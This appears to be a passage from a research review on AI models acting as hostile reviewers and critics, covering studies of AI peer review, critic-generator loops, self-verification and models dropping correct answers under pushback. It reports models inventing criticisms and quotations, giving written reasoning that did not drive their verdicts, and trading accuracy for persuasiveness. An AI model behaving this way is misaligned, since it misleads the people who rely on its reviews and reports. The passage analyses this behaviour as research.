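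Another explanation is that models imitate the human texts they learn from, and human polemics contain exaggeration, insinuation and falsehood. A request for a polemic could make all of these more likely, even if the user wanted only severity. Hosseini and Horbach (2023), in *Publisher Correction*, give an old example. They asked ChatGPT for a "cynical review" of an early study of COVID-19 patients in Wuhan, and supplied only its title, date and place of publication. ChatGPT opened its reply by calling the study "yet another example of the questionable research coming out of China". A prejudiced critic might write this, and it contains nothing about the study's methods.

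Training may also reward convincing justifications more than correct ones, because raters can more easily judge whether an answer sounds persuasive than whether it is true. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest relevant experiment, in which 19 models tried to change the political opinions of 76,977 people in Britain. The researchers also checked the accuracy of 466,769 claims the models made.

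Models prompted to supply facts and evidence shifted opinions by 10.6 percentage points, compared with 8.3 for models prompted only to be persuasive. One version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation with the first prompt and fewer than 10 with other prompts. The researchers also trained a separate model to predict which replies would change people's minds, and used it to choose the best of at least 12 candidate replies at each turn. This made two open-weight Llama models 2.3 points more persuasive.

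When these methods made the models more persuasive, they also made the models' claims less accurate. Choosing the most convincing of 12 replies resembles training on human approval, so the result somewhat supports the training explanation. But the prompts alone had a similar effect, which obedience or imitation could explain equally well.

The result also matters for anyone who asks a hostile reviewer for detailed evidence. If 10% of a model's claims are false, ten claims will contain one false claim on average, and 25 will contain two or three. If the share of false claims also rises with detail, their number will grow even faster.

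### How to tell the explanations apart

All three explanations may be partly right. But they make different predictions, which researchers could test on works whose flaws they already know.

To test obedience, researchers could ask a model for a verdict without suggesting one, require it to argue for the opposite verdict, and then repeat the original request. Repeating and rewording the questions, as Carro and colleagues did, would show whether the initial verdict was stable. If the model returned to that verdict after arguing against it, the required conclusion probably affected only the requested text. If it kept the opposite verdict, its own argument probably influenced its later answer, which would fit Shapira and colleagues' view that models treat assertions in their context as evidence.

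To test whether models make false statements because they imitate the kind of writing requested, researchers could require the same verdict in two styles, such as a sober legal opinion and an angry pamphlet. If imitation is a cause, the pamphlet should contain more false statements, even if both prompts forbid them.

Researchers could test the training explanation by comparing versions of one model from before and after its training on human ratings. They could also reward the opposite behaviour. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) describes models that score legal answers for use in training. Its labellers must judge whether the legal context supports an answer's main conclusion and other important claims, and must not count an overlap in topic as support. If training with such scores sharply reduced invented findings under the same hostile prompt, that would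 show that invention depends heavily on what training rewards. No published experiment appears to have combined these tests.

### What written reasoning does not show

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, but this text can mislead readers about how the model reached its verdict. When the prompt contains a required conclusion, the verdict is in the context before the model writes its first reason, so the reasons can't be the source of the verdict, even if they seem to lead carefully to it.

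When a model is not told what to conclude, its written reasons may or may not have produced its verdict, and the text can look the same either way. In *Context Over Content*, a sentence about consequences made AI judges more lenient, but their reasoning never mentioned it. Zhang and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B did not follow its own reasoning. It wrote that it should check whether the current case and an earlier one shared any facts, and stop if they didn't. The two cases shared none, but it then claimed that they shared two and argued from those.

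A model can cite a real rule that played no part in its decision. *Cited but Not Consulted* (2026), an audit of models' written legal reasoning, warns against treating legal citations as sufficient evidence that the reasoning is faithful to how the model reached its answer.

A better test is to change the stated reason and see whether the verdict changes. Suppose a model, asked neutrally, rejects the Mill Street proposal, citing lost sales at three shops. Someone could edit the memo so that all 12 shops gained sales, then ask again in a new conversation. If the model still rejects the proposal, now citing parking, the lost sales were not essential to its verdict. They may still have contributed, since a proposal can have several independent faults. But if the model still rejects the proposal after every fault it cited has been removed, its stated reasons probably did not determine the verdict.

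This test concerns where a verdict came from, not whether the objections are true. A model that had to reject the memo might still correctly point out that the trial lacked a comparison street.

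## How much AI criticism holds up when experts check it

Most experiments on hostile wording measure verdicts or scores. The best estimates of how often an AI reviewer is right come from other studies, in which people checked each criticism. But none of the main studies of this kind told the reviewer to be hostile, and the most detailed one told it to be careful.

### Experts rate reviews of 82 papers

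Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, gave three AI reviewers the pre-peer-review manuscripts of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals, mostly *Nature Communications*. Then 45 scientists, each working on papers close to their own field, spent 469 hours rating 2,960 separate criticisms from the AI reviews and the journals' human reviews.

The AI reviewers were GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro. Each could open the paper's supplementary files and code, run programs and search the web, but Kim and colleagues blocked the sites where it might have found the published version. The prompt was close to the opposite of a hostile one. It put factual accuracy first, warned that experts would check every claim, and allowed at most five criticisms, or none if the reviewer found no significant problem.

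The scientists first decided whether the main point of a criticism was correct and clearly stated, and marked it incorrect if they had even a slight doubt. They rated the significance of each correct criticism from 0 to 2. If a criticism was at least marginally significant, they also judged whether the reviewer had given enough evidence. The last column of the table shows the share of criticisms that were correct, highly significant and well supported.

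| Reviewer | Correct | Average significance | Enough evidence | Composite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-rated human | 92.3% | 1.39 | 92.2% | 48.2% |
| Lowest-rated human | 79.1% | 1.30 | 89.7% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 97.1% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 96.5% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 89.5% | 50.2% |

The scientists chose the top-rated and the lowest-rated human reviewer separately for each paper. They rejected 14% to 18% of the AI criticisms, compared with 8% of the top-rated human's. GPT-5.2 still scored 11.6 points higher than the top-rated human on the composite in a paper-by-paper comparison (95% confidence interval 3.0 to 20.3), because more of its correct criticisms were important and well supported. The other two models did not differ significantly from the top-rated human.

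The limit of five criticisms probably helped the models here. AI reviews averaged 4.2 criticisms and human reviews 8.8, so the models had to leave out minor points that humans could include. Top-rated humans also produced more good criticism in total, with 544 criticisms that passed all three tests, compared with 259 from GPT-5.2.

The share of criticisms that were rejected only approximates the share that were invented. Some rejected criticisms may just have been unclear. The scientists judged each criticism's main point, so one with a false supporting detail could still count as correct. For example, GiveWell's concern about piped water was sound and might have counted as correct despite its made-up focus groups.

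Experts also disagree about which criticisms are correct. Two scientists independently rated the criticisms of 27 papers, and agreed on 87.6% of the AI criticisms and 84.7% of the human ones. If they were about equally strict, the published agreement statistics imply that both rejected about 7% of the AI criticisms but only about 2% of the human ones. The shares rejected by at least one scientist were closer, at about 20% and 17%. Clear-cut errors were therefore probably more common in the AI reviews than the headline percentages suggest.

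### How often human reviewers are wrong

Human reviewers also make false criticisms of papers. In *ReviewScore*, Ryu, Jang and colleagues (2025) had 15 graduate students in AI check reviews of 40 papers submitted to the ICLR conferences of 2021 to 2023. They called a reported weakness "misinformed" if it was false or rested on a false premise, and a question misinformed if the paper already answered it. 15.2% of the weaknesses and 26.4% of the questions were misinformed.

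A review can depend on a false premise without stating it. The objection to the library's reading club, that a successful club would not need to run again, depends on the premise that nobody repeats a success. The definition therefore covers reasoning errors as well as fabricated facts.

The 15.2% figure is close to the 14% to 18% of criticisms that experts rejected in the AI reviews, but the two studies differ in their fields, their checkers and their definitions of an error. A fairer comparison is with the lowest-rated humans in Kim and colleagues' study, where experts rejected 21% of those humans' criticisms. A carefully instructed AI reviewer from late 2025 seems to have been about as accurate as an ordinary human referee and less accurate than a very good one.

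The high figure for questions also matters, because a question that the paper already answers falsely implies that something is missing. People also overlook parts of long documents.

### Which faults the experts noticed

The scientists in Kim and colleagues' study could add comments to their ratings, and 260 comments described a weakness of the AI reviews. The most common complaint, made in 54 comments, was that the AI reviewer did not know what was normal in the field. Another 46 comments described harsh or unrealistic demands, and 37 said the reviewer claimed something was missing from a paper that contained it. These counts indicate which faults bothered the experts but do not measure how often each fault occurred.

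In one case, GPT-5.2 objected that a particle physics paper did not publish enough detail for outsiders to reproduce its analysis. The expert agreed that the details were missing but called the criticism irrelevant, because physicists at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, keep this material inside the collaboration. The criticism is inflated, at least by the field's standards, though someone who thinks the field should publish more could reasonably disagree with the expert.

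Claude Opus 4.5 falsely claimed that a paper on air pollution in China had not corrected for a known bias in climate models, which tend to underestimate fine-particle pollution there. The bias is real, but the paper described a correction for it, with an equation. A reader who knew the subject but had not read the methods section closely might well have believed the criticism.

Kim and colleagues attribute such mistakes to how AI agents handle long material. When an agent has read too much text, it replaces the earlier parts with a summary and may lose details it needs later. This explanation is plausible and would apply to a hostile review of any long document.

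The complaints about harshness are the most relevant to hostile reviews, because the models made excessive demands even though the prompt had told them to raise only significant problems. An instruction to be harsh would strengthen a tendency the models already have, at least with scientific papers.

### Why an unmatched criticism may be right

Expert checking is expensive, so many researchers compare a reviewer's findings with a list of known flaws instead. Any finding not on the list counts against precision. This works for planted errors in a short program, but nobody has a complete list of a scientific paper's weaknesses.

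Treating one review as the answer key for another can make correct criticisms look wrong. In Kim and colleagues' data, only about 26% of one human reviewer's criticisms also appeared in another human's review of the same paper. The first reviewer's precision would therefore be about 26% by this method, even though experts considered most human criticisms correct.

In the same data, about 26% of the AI criticisms (95% confidence interval 16% to 35%) had no counterpart in any human review. Experts rated 81.8% of these correct, compared with 84.4% of those that a human had also raised, and the difference was not statistically significant. The criticisms that only AI raised were slightly less important. Among the correct ones, 58% were highly significant, compared with 64% of those with a human counterpart. GPT-5.4 did the matching, and its labels agreed with human labels on about 93% of a test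 set.

*Tree-of-Concerns* (2026) examines what unmatched findings contain. Its system looks for unacknowledged limitations in papers. Five "skeptics" each search for one kind of limitation, such as weak experimental methods or missing details, and another model defends the paper. The skeptics have an adversarial role, but they are described in the prompt as "rigorous but fair" and may return nothing if they find no concrete concern.

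The researchers compared the system's output on 100 papers with limitations that reviewers or later papers had pointed out. Only 40.3% of its findings matched. They then classified 100 of the unmatched findings by hand:

| What the finding was | Share of unmatched findings |
|---|---|
| A real limitation, described more narrowly than on the list | 40% |
| A plausible limitation that nobody had recorded | 27% |
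| A limitation that the authors had already acknowledged | 20% |
| Incorrect | 13% |

So 67% were plausible criticisms that weren't on the list. The incorrect ones included made-up statistics, references to the wrong figure, and complaints that comparisons were missing when they were in the supplementary tables.

If the sample is representative and all the matched findings are right, these shares imply that roughly 8% of all findings were incorrect and another 12% were real limitations wrongly described as unacknowledged. On those assumptions, up to 20% of findings were invented, far below the 60% that a reader might infer from a precision of 40%.

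The estimate may be too favourable, because the researchers graded their own system and had a reason to find its unmatched criticisms plausible. They acknowledge this risk of bias and also report that only 62% of the system's quotations appeared word for word in the papers, although the prompt said "Never manufacture a quote." They think the skeptics were combining passages from different sections. Even then, a paraphrase presented as a quotation misstates the paper's wording, even if the criticism it supports is sound.

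### Newer models against strong human reviewers

A more recent comparison, King and Worthington's *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (2026), is much more favourable to AI. It used 124 papers that university faculty had submitted to rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays experts to review drafts before they go to a journal. Of 74 authors who answered a survey, 88% rated the quality of their human review high or very high.

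Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed each paper twice. For one review, it received the manuscript and the same guidelines as the human reviewers, which asked for constructive suggestions throughout the paper. For the other, it had a prompt written for the model and could search the web. GPT-5.5 then compared the AI and human reviews, and former journal editors judged a sample of the pairs.

The AI reviews did better than the human reviews on every criterion. They contained no fabricated sources, and their rate of incorrect claims was about a third of the human rate. This seems to conflict with Kim and colleagues' finding that AI reviewers were less accurate than the top-rated human. The newer model may explain much of the difference. Claude also read only a manuscript in the condition with the shared guidelines, so it had fewer chances to lose track of material spread over several files. The two studies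 covered different subjects and checked the reviews differently, so we can't tell how much each factor contributed.

AI judges are a possible weakness of this design because they can score some models far higher than experts do, but not others. Kim and colleagues built a benchmark in which an AI judge replaces the scientists and applies the same three tests. When GPT-5.2 reviewed largely the same papers again, the AI judge gave it a composite score of 89%, compared with 60% from the human experts. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 75% with the AI judge and 53% with the experts, while Gemini 3.0 Pro scored only three points higher with the AI judge.

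To guard against this, King and Worthington chose a judge from a different company, rewrote the human reviews in the AI's style to test whether style affected the result, and checked the reviews' claims against the manuscripts. Their human editors also preferred the AI reviews, so the overall preference for AI does not depend on GPT-5.5 alone. King and Worthington did not measure whether authors who followed the AI reviews ended up with better papers.

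King and Worthington also cite two journal studies with differing results. One compared reviews of 119 articles in *BMJ Open*, a medical journal, and found that human reviewers made more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT. The other had two editors rate reviews of 40 manuscripts at a cardiology journal without knowing who had written the reviews. The editors preferred those by Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini on five of seven criteria. Both results can be right, since a review can score well on most criteria while raising a narrower range of points. King and Worthington's summary does not give the prompts used in either study, and neither result, as they describe it, measures how many criticisms were false.

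### A task where AI reviewers missed nearly everything

Good results on scientific papers do not carry over to every kind of work. Yang, He and Zhou (2026), in *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch*, studied instruction files, which tell AI programming agents in plain language how to work on a project, such as which commands to run or which folders to leave alone. No automatic test can show whether a rule in these files is sensible.

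The researchers collected and verified by hand 1,912 concerns that people had raised about changes to these files. They then ran the ordinary review commands of three programming tools on the same changes, giving each tool access to the whole project. OpenCode, running DeepSeek V4 Pro, found 3.9% of the concerns; Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, found 3.2%; and Codex, running GPT-5.5, found 1.3%. Together, the three tools found 6.9%.

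These hit rates don't show how many of the tools' own findings were true, because a tool got no credit for a valid concern that no human had raised. Many of the human concerns, such as whether a rule should exist at all, also required knowledge of the project. Low effort was part of the problem too, since about a third of Codex's reviews were dismissals of under 600 characters. A sterner instruction might help with that, but Yang and colleagues did not test one.

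The tools missed all 38 human concerns about content that a person or an AI had apparently made up when writing the files. OpenCode praised one file for avoiding an old folder, but the human reviewer had complained that the folder never existed.

Yang and colleagues also describe two tools making the same false objection. A file named Java 21 as the current long-term support version of the programming language, and a human reviewer confirmed this. Codex and Claude Code both replied that Java 25 was the latest and told the author to update the file. Yang and colleagues describe Java 25 as invented.

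But Java 25 did become a long-term-support version in September 2025. The human reviewer was presumably right when the change was proposed, and the models, which reviewed it later, probably applied newer knowledge to an older file. The objection was wrong at the time of the change but not invented. Experts in Kim and colleagues' study wrote nine comments about a similar fault, in which AI reviewers cited evidence that had appeared after the manuscript.

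The Java case shows why agreement between two models is weak confirmation. Models from different companies can make the same mistake because they learn from much of the same material. They also tend to raise the same criticisms. Kim and colleagues paired criticisms from different reviewers of the same paper and found that 21% of AI pairs made the same point, compared with 3% of human pairs.

### What the rates mean for a hostile pass

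These studies give good reasons to take AI criticism seriously. They also suggest that a hostile review will contain some false criticisms, since reviewers made them even when told to be accurate. Even if 86% of criticisms are correct, as with GPT-5.2, a review with five criticisms has slightly more than a 50% chance of containing at least one that an expert would reject, assuming the errors are independent.

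The 86% figure may not hold for hostile reviews, because the reviewers in Kim and colleagues' study reported only their strongest suspicions. Suppose a model's five best criticisms are right 85% of the time, and a hostile instruction makes it add ten weaker ones that are right half the time. On average, just over nine of the 15 will be correct, or 62%. The model is still as good at telling correct criticisms from incorrect ones, but it now reports criticisms that it would otherwise have left out.

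Kim and colleagues' benchmark shows a similar result with real tools. The table gives the average number of criticisms per paper, the share that passed all three tests, and the share of good human criticisms that the tool also raised. An AI judge rated the criticisms, so comparisons within one model are more reliable than the percentages themselves.

| Tool | Model | Criticisms per paper | Passed all three tests | Good human criticisms found |
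|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAIReview, no limit | Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.6 | 58% | 41% |
| Kim and colleagues' tool, at most 5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 4.7 | 71% | 39% |
| Kim and colleagues' tool, at most 5 | GPT-5.4 | 3.6 | 94% | 27% |
| Kim and colleagues' tool, at most 15 | GPT-5.4 | 7.4 | 95% | 42% |

With Claude Opus 4.7, the tool without a limit produced about 14 more criticisms per paper but found hardly any more of the problems that human reviewers had raised. Some of the extra criticisms may still have been useful, and the tools also differ in other ways. GPT-5.4 found many more problems when its limit was raised from five criticisms to 15, with no loss of quality. It used only about half of the new allowance, whereas a required minimum of 15 would have forced it to write more.

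An adversarial role does not always lower precision. *Tree-of-Concerns* also tested simpler prompts. When a model was asked to list a paper's unacknowledged limitations, 14.4% of its findings matched the study's list of known limitations. When it was asked to act as an expert skeptic and reason step by step, 22.5% matched, and it found more of the known limitations. The skeptic prompt changed the method as well as the role, so the role may not explain the improvement. In the full system, by contrast, a second round of follow-up objections reduced the share that matched from 40.3% to 22.1% and barely increased the number of known limitations found. Part of that drop reflects narrower wording rather than false criticism.

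Precision also depends on the quality of the work under review, as the library example showed. All 82 papers in Kim and colleagues' study were eventually published, but the reviewers saw early versions that still had real problems. Precision would probably be lower for a contract or proof that several experts have already corrected.

To measure the effect of hostility, researchers could give the same models a hostile prompt, have them review the same 82 manuscripts, and ask scientists to rate the new criticisms.

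## What happens when someone acts on invented criticism

An invented finding does most of its harm when someone acts on it. Suppose someone gives a model the Mill Street memo, along with the review that falsely says most of the shops lost sales, and asks for a corrected version. The model changes "nine of the 12 shops reported higher sales" to "most shops reported lower sales". The recommendation to extend the trial no longer fits, so the model changes that too. A councillor who reads only the new memo can't tell that both changes came from a false finding.

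An author who checked sentence 3 would have rejected the finding. In many automated systems, a generator model produces the work, a critic model objects to it, and the generator revises without making that check. The experiments on this question all test models acting on criticism, so people who know their own work well may accept fewer false objections than these results suggest.

### A critic and a generator clean data

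*When Helping Hurts and How to Fix It* (Parmar, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) contains the most detailed measurements. It studies data cleaning, which means correcting mistakes in tables, such as duplicate records or inconsistent dates. The generator read a small table and a goal, such as standardising phone numbers, then wrote a plan of cleaning steps. The critic compared each step with the table and accepted it, rejected it or asked for a revision, for up to three rounds. The critic's prompt included an incentive to find errors and instructions to challenge edge cases and look for missed problems, but it also allowed the critic to accept a step.

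The researchers used three collections of tasks, in which the model had to write cleaning plans, find planted errors in tables, or answer questions about tables. They scored the plans mainly by the share of steps that referred to columns the table actually had.

| Model | Tasks | Valid steps, no critic | Valid steps, with critic | Perfect plans | Plans with no valid step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
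| Claude 4 Sonnet | 50 | 87.1% | 85.5% | 22 → 28 | 0 → 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 20 | 79.6% | 66.7% | 13 → 11 | 3 → 6 |
| Qwen3 235B | 50 | 91.2% | 78.5% | 44 → 34 | 4 → 9 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 50 | 80.0% | 64.5% | 30 → 21 | 7 → 10 |

The average fell for all four models, but none of the drops was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. A later test of Claude on 84 tasks found a significant drop, from 81.4% to 74.3%. Gemini's result is weak evidence about the effect of criticism, because Gemini left three tasks unfinished without the critic and six with it, a difference large enough to account for its whole drop.

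The damage also stayed mostly in the plans. When a program carried out Claude's plans, 89.4% of the cells in the cleaned tables were right without the critic and 89.9% with it. The program skipped any step it couldn't carry out, so a step for a nonexistent column did nothing. Text has no such safeguard, so a false sentence stays in it until somebody removes it.

### Accepting nearly every objection

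To see how the plans got worse, Parmar and colleagues analysed transcripts from 50 tasks. The adversarial critic raised 23.5 points per task, compared with 2.9 for a critic that only checked facts. The generator agreed with 95.3% of the adversarial critic's points. The exchange added steps to the plans, and 51.9% of those steps had no basis in the data. The researchers call this "critique-induced confusion".

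The 51.9% figure covers only the added steps, so the share of objections that were invented remains unknown. The generator accepted about 22 points per task, but plans grew only from about 10 steps to 13, so most of those points must have altered existing steps or changed nothing.

The paper's counts suggest that the main problem was unnecessary additions, although the paper describes the generator as giving up correct steps for invented ones. With or without the critic, the plans covered about 79% of the columns that needed cleaning. But with the critic, only 35% of the columns that the plans set out to clean needed it, down from 46% without. An author who accepts every objection to an essay may similarly keep all the good points but make them harder to find by adding needless caveats.

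How readily a model agrees with the critic can't fully explain the losses. Qwen3 agreed with only about 60% of the critic's points, yet its plans lost more than Claude's in both comparisons.

The critic seemed to do the most harm when plans were already good. On tasks where the generator alone scored at least 95%, adding the critic lowered the score by 6.3 points. On tasks where the generator alone scored below 60%, the critic raised the score by 3.2 points. Some of this pattern would appear even with a useless critic, because a nearly perfect score has little room to rise and a very low one may partly reflect bad luck.

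### Why a critic helped to find errors

A critic helped much more when the task was to find wrong cells in a table. Claude's F1 score, which combines precision and hit rate on a scale from 0 to 100, rose from 19.1 to 46.5. Its precision rose from 28% to 69% and its hit rate from 17% to 44%. It did better with the critic on 80 of the 100 tables and worse on 11.

Parmar and colleagues explain that the critic could look up each suspect cell and remove false alarms. That accounts for the higher precision but not the higher hit rate, since removing items from a list can't add errors the list had missed. The critic must also have led the generator to new errors. A majority vote among five independent answers scored only 17.6, so extra attempts alone didn't help.

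The generator in this task listed suspected errors, so the critic was in effect checking a review. A second model may therefore be more useful for checking a hostile reviewer's findings than for attacking the original work.

The gains varied widely. Qwen3 and DeepSeek gained between seven and eight points. Gemini appeared to gain 31, but most of its answers without the critic were in a format that the scoring program couldn't read. Stricter formatting instructions reduced the critic's advantage to 1.4 points. On 15 tables with at least 10,000 rows, Claude gained 10 points.

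A critic also improved Claude's score by 26 points on replacing wrong values with right ones. This task requires new content, as a cleaning plan does, but the critic can compare each replacement with the rest of the table. The critic's ability to check each item seems to matter more than whether the generator is finding faults or writing something new.

### Six ways to instruct the critic

The researchers then tried six versions of the critic's prompt. The adversarial version told the critic to find errors and challenge every claim, and another removed the adversarial language. The other four were a fact-checking prompt, a collaborative prompt, a checklist and a minimal prompt. The table shows how many points each critic added to or subtracted from the generator's score without a critic.

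| Critic | Cleaning plans | Filling in missing values | Finding wrong cells | Questions about errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | −6.7 | −2.0 | +18.5 | −2.0 |
| Adversarial language removed | −7.4 | −3.0 | +21.9 | +1.0 |
| Fact-checking | −2.9 | −1.5 | +12.3 | +1.0 |
| Constructive | −2.8 | −1.5 | +27.2 | +4.0 |
| Checklist | +1.2 | −10.5 | +12.6 | 0.0 |
| Minimal | +1.1 | −6.5 | +22.6 | −16.0 |

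Milder wording could greatly reduce the number of objections. The fact-checking and checklist critics each raised roughly three points per task, about an eighth as many as the adversarial critic. But fewer objections didn't reliably prevent harm, and all six critics made the generator worse at filling in missing values.

The first two rows are the most informative about hostility. On 100 cleaning plans, the loss was about the same without the adversarial language (7.4 points) as with it (6.7 points), so the hostile words were probably not the main cause of the damage on this task. But the test measured the revised plans, so it doesn't show whether the two critics invented the same number of faults.

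A calm instruction can also produce bad objections. The checklist critic tested whether each proposed value already existed in the table, and it wrongly rejected 66.3% of valid answers. That test is a sensible way to catch an invented column name, but the right replacement for a missing value often appears nowhere in the table.

Small differences between the rows mean little. Some of the results for cleaning plans and wrong cells come from only 20 tasks, and the paper marks none of the changes in the two writing tasks as statistically significant. The generator alone scored 30.1 at finding wrong cells in these runs and 19.1 in the main experiment, which used a different selection of tasks.

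### When criticism does more good than harm

Parmar and colleagues derive a simple condition for when a critic improves a piece of work. They treat the work as a set of items, such as table cells or steps in a plan, and use three quantities:

- p_g is the share of items that were right before the criticism.
- p_c is the critic's accuracy, the probability that it judges an item correctly.
- p_r is the probability that the generator produces a right replacement after the critic has correctly found an error.

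An item improves if it was wrong (probability 1 − p_g), the critic notices (p_c) and the generator repairs it (p_r). An item gets worse if it was right (p_g) and the critic wrongly objects (1 − p_c), assuming that the generator then spoils it. Criticism therefore helps when

(1 − p_g) · p_c · p_r > p_g · (1 − p_c)

The rate at which the generator accepts objections cancels out of the condition because it multiplies both sides, but only if the rate is the same for true and false objections. In that case, a generator that accepts fewer objections makes fewer repairs and spoils fewer right items, in the same proportion.

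Suppose the critic judges 80% of items correctly and the generator repairs half of the errors that the critic finds. Dividing both sides of the condition by (1 − p_g) · (1 − p_c) gives

p_g / (1 − p_g) < p_r · p_c / (1 − p_c) = 0.5 · 0.8 / 0.2 = 2

So criticism helps only if fewer than two thirds of the items were already right. The next table applies the same numbers to 100 items.

| Right before | Errors repaired | Right items spoiled | Right after |
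|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20 | 10 | 60 |
| 80 | 8 | 16 | 72 |
| 90 | 4 | 18 | 76 |

The same critic improves a poor draft but damages a good one. The limit also depends on how hard the errors are to repair. If the generator could repair every error the critic found, the limit would rise from 67% to 80%. With a repair rate of 0.2, the researchers' estimate for open-ended writing, it would fall to 44%.

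### Problems with the condition

The condition uses one accuracy for right and wrong items alike, although a critic may be much better at one than the other. Imagine two critics that each judge 80% of items correctly when half the items are wrong. A cautious one catches 65% of the errors and objects to 5% of the right items. A suspicious one catches 95% of the errors but objects to 35% of the right items. Replacing p_c with the hit rate H, and 1 − p_c with the false alarm rate F, gives

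(1 − p_g) · H · p_r > p_g · F

With a repair rate of one half, the cautious critic helps as long as fewer than 87% of the items were right, and the suspicious critic helps as long as fewer than 58% were. The original condition gives a limit of 67% for both critics, so it can't represent the main risk of a hostile instruction, which is that it lowers the critic's decision threshold.

The published test of the condition is also weaker than it looks. Parmar and colleagues report that the condition correctly predicts whether a critic helps or harms on nine types of task, and they list a tenth on which the critic had no effect. The other published figures let us calculate how accurate the critic must be for the condition to predict a benefit, but they give the critic's actual accuracy only as "high" or "low".

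| Task | Starting score (p_g) | Assumed p_r | Accuracy required | Published accuracy | Change with critic, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding wrong cells | 0.19 | 1.0 | 19% | high | +27 |
| Repairing wrong cells | 0.21 | 0.5 | 35% | high | +26 |
| Locating a single error | 0.67 | 1.0 | 67% | high | 0 |
| Questions about errors | 0.82 | 1.0 | 82% | high | +2 |
| Matching records | 0.98 | 1.0 | 98% | high | +2 |
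| Profiling a table, several answers | 0.54 | 0.2 | 85% | low | −2 |
| Filling in missing values | 0.76 | 0.2 | 94% | low | −12 |
| Writing cleaning plans | 0.87 | 0.2 | 97% | low | −2 |
| Profiling a table, one answer | 0.92 | 0.2 | 98% | low | −15 |
| Matching columns | 0.97 | 0.4 | 99% | low | −1 |

The two large gains and the losses are easy to predict, because even a poor critic would meet the requirement for those gains and almost no critic would meet it for the losses. If every critic in the table had an accuracy of 83%, the condition would still predict eight of the nine directions, missing only the two-point gain in matching records. The labels "high" and "low" therefore add very little to the predictions, which depend mostly on the starting scores and the repair rates. The repair rates are rough estimates, and some of the starting scores are F1 scores, which don't measure the share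 of items that are right.

The paper also applies the condition to 19 published comparisons in other fields and finds no case where the condition wrongly predicts a benefit. These predictions use the same two labels for the critic's accuracy.

A further test does use numbers, but it has two problems. It predicts that a critic will help whenever p_c is greater than p_g, which matches the condition only if the generator repairs every error the critic finds. It also estimates the critic's accuracy at finding wrong cells from the precision of the final answers, so a rise in precision counts as evidence that the critic was accurate enough to cause it.

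The condition also leaves out added items, which seem to have caused much of the trouble in the cleaning plans. An extended version is meant to account for false objections that spoil later steps. It multiplies the expected change by 1 − ρβ, where ρ measures how much the steps depend on each other and β measures how many steps one bad objection corrupts. But this factor shrinks a predicted loss as the damage spreads, when the loss should grow.

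The condition is still useful for explaining why a good draft needs a more accurate critic than a bad draft does, but it isn't well enough supported to predict the effect of a particular hostile review.

### When a model criticises its own answers

A model can also make its work worse by acting on its own false criticism. In *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models on Reasoning and Planning* (2025), Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati had GPT-4 solve puzzles, check its answers and try again whenever it found a fault, for up to 15 rounds. The checking prompts asked whether an answer was correct and were not hostile.

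| Puzzle | First answers right | Right after self-criticism | Correct answers rejected in a separate test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making 24 from four numbers | 5% | 3% | 21% |
| Colouring a network | 16% | 2% | 96% |
| Planning how to stack blocks | 40% | 55% | 15% |
| The block puzzle in disguised wording | 4% | 0% | 97% |

Self-criticism helped with the ordinary block puzzle, where GPT-4 rejected few correct plans. It did the most damage in network colouring, which means colouring the points of a network so that no two connected points share a colour. In the separate test, GPT-4 rejected 113 of 118 correct colourings.

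GPT-4's overall accuracy in that test was 72%. A critic that rejected every colouring would have scored 76%, because 382 of the 500 were wrong. GPT-4 would count as a fairly good critic here under Parmar and colleagues' condition, although it accepted wrong colourings slightly more often than right ones.

GPT-4 usually justified these rejections with invented facts. When it reviewed 100 correct colourings, it invented a connection between two points in 72 of them and misstated a colour in 29. Only two reviews contained no such error. When it reviewed 100 random colourings, which had 736 real faults in total, 66 of its reviews contained no invented facts. Stechly and colleagues point out that a guess is more likely to hit a real fault when the work has many.

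In the arithmetic puzzle, GPT-4 sometimes made a reasoning error by marking an expression wrong after working out that it equalled 24, as required.

The researchers also replaced GPT-4's checking with a conventional program that made no mistakes. Accuracy in network colouring rose to 38% when the program reported only that an answer was wrong, and to 34% when it listed every fault, so the extra detail didn't help. Accuracy reached 40% when GPT-4 made 15 fresh attempts and the program picked out a correct one. Detailed feedback did help with the ordinary block puzzle, where naming the first error raised accuracy from 60% to 87%.

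These results come from a 2023 version of GPT-4 and exaggerate the danger with current models. Even with the old model, asking for step-by-step checking raised final accuracy in the arithmetic puzzle from 3% to 32%, though it didn't fix the problem in network colouring. The more recent critics that Elasky and colleagues tested objected to far fewer right answers, between 1% and 16% of them.

Self-checking doesn't necessarily help a newer model, however. When Parmar and colleagues let Claude 4 Sonnet check its own cleaning plans by running code on the data, 80.1% of its steps were valid, compared with 81.4% without the check. The difference was not significant, and Claude avoided the collapse seen with GPT-4.

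### Giving up correct answers

A model may abandon a right answer even when a reviewer doesn't invent a specific fault. *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (Chang and Geng, 2026) tested this with questions about cause and effect that a model gets wrong if it mistakes a correlation for a cause. When asked "Are you sure?", GPT-5.2 abandoned 20% of its correct answers in one test and 8% in another. The same question led it to correct only about a quarter of its wrong answers.

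Since GPT-5.2 answered 96.3% of the questions correctly at first, asking "Are you sure?" every time would do more harm than good. Out of 1,000 answers, the model would correct about nine of the 37 wrong ones but abandon nearly 80 of the 963 right ones, even at the lower rate of 8%.

Chang and Geng then separated the claim that an answer was wrong from the reasons for doubting it. Prompts that told the model "you were incorrect" made it abandon 10% to 31% of its correct answers. In another version, a second model criticised the reasoning without knowing the right answer, and the prompt didn't say that the answer was wrong. In about 300 tests of this version on GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-5.2, neither model gave up a correct answer, though the true rate could still be as high as about 1%.

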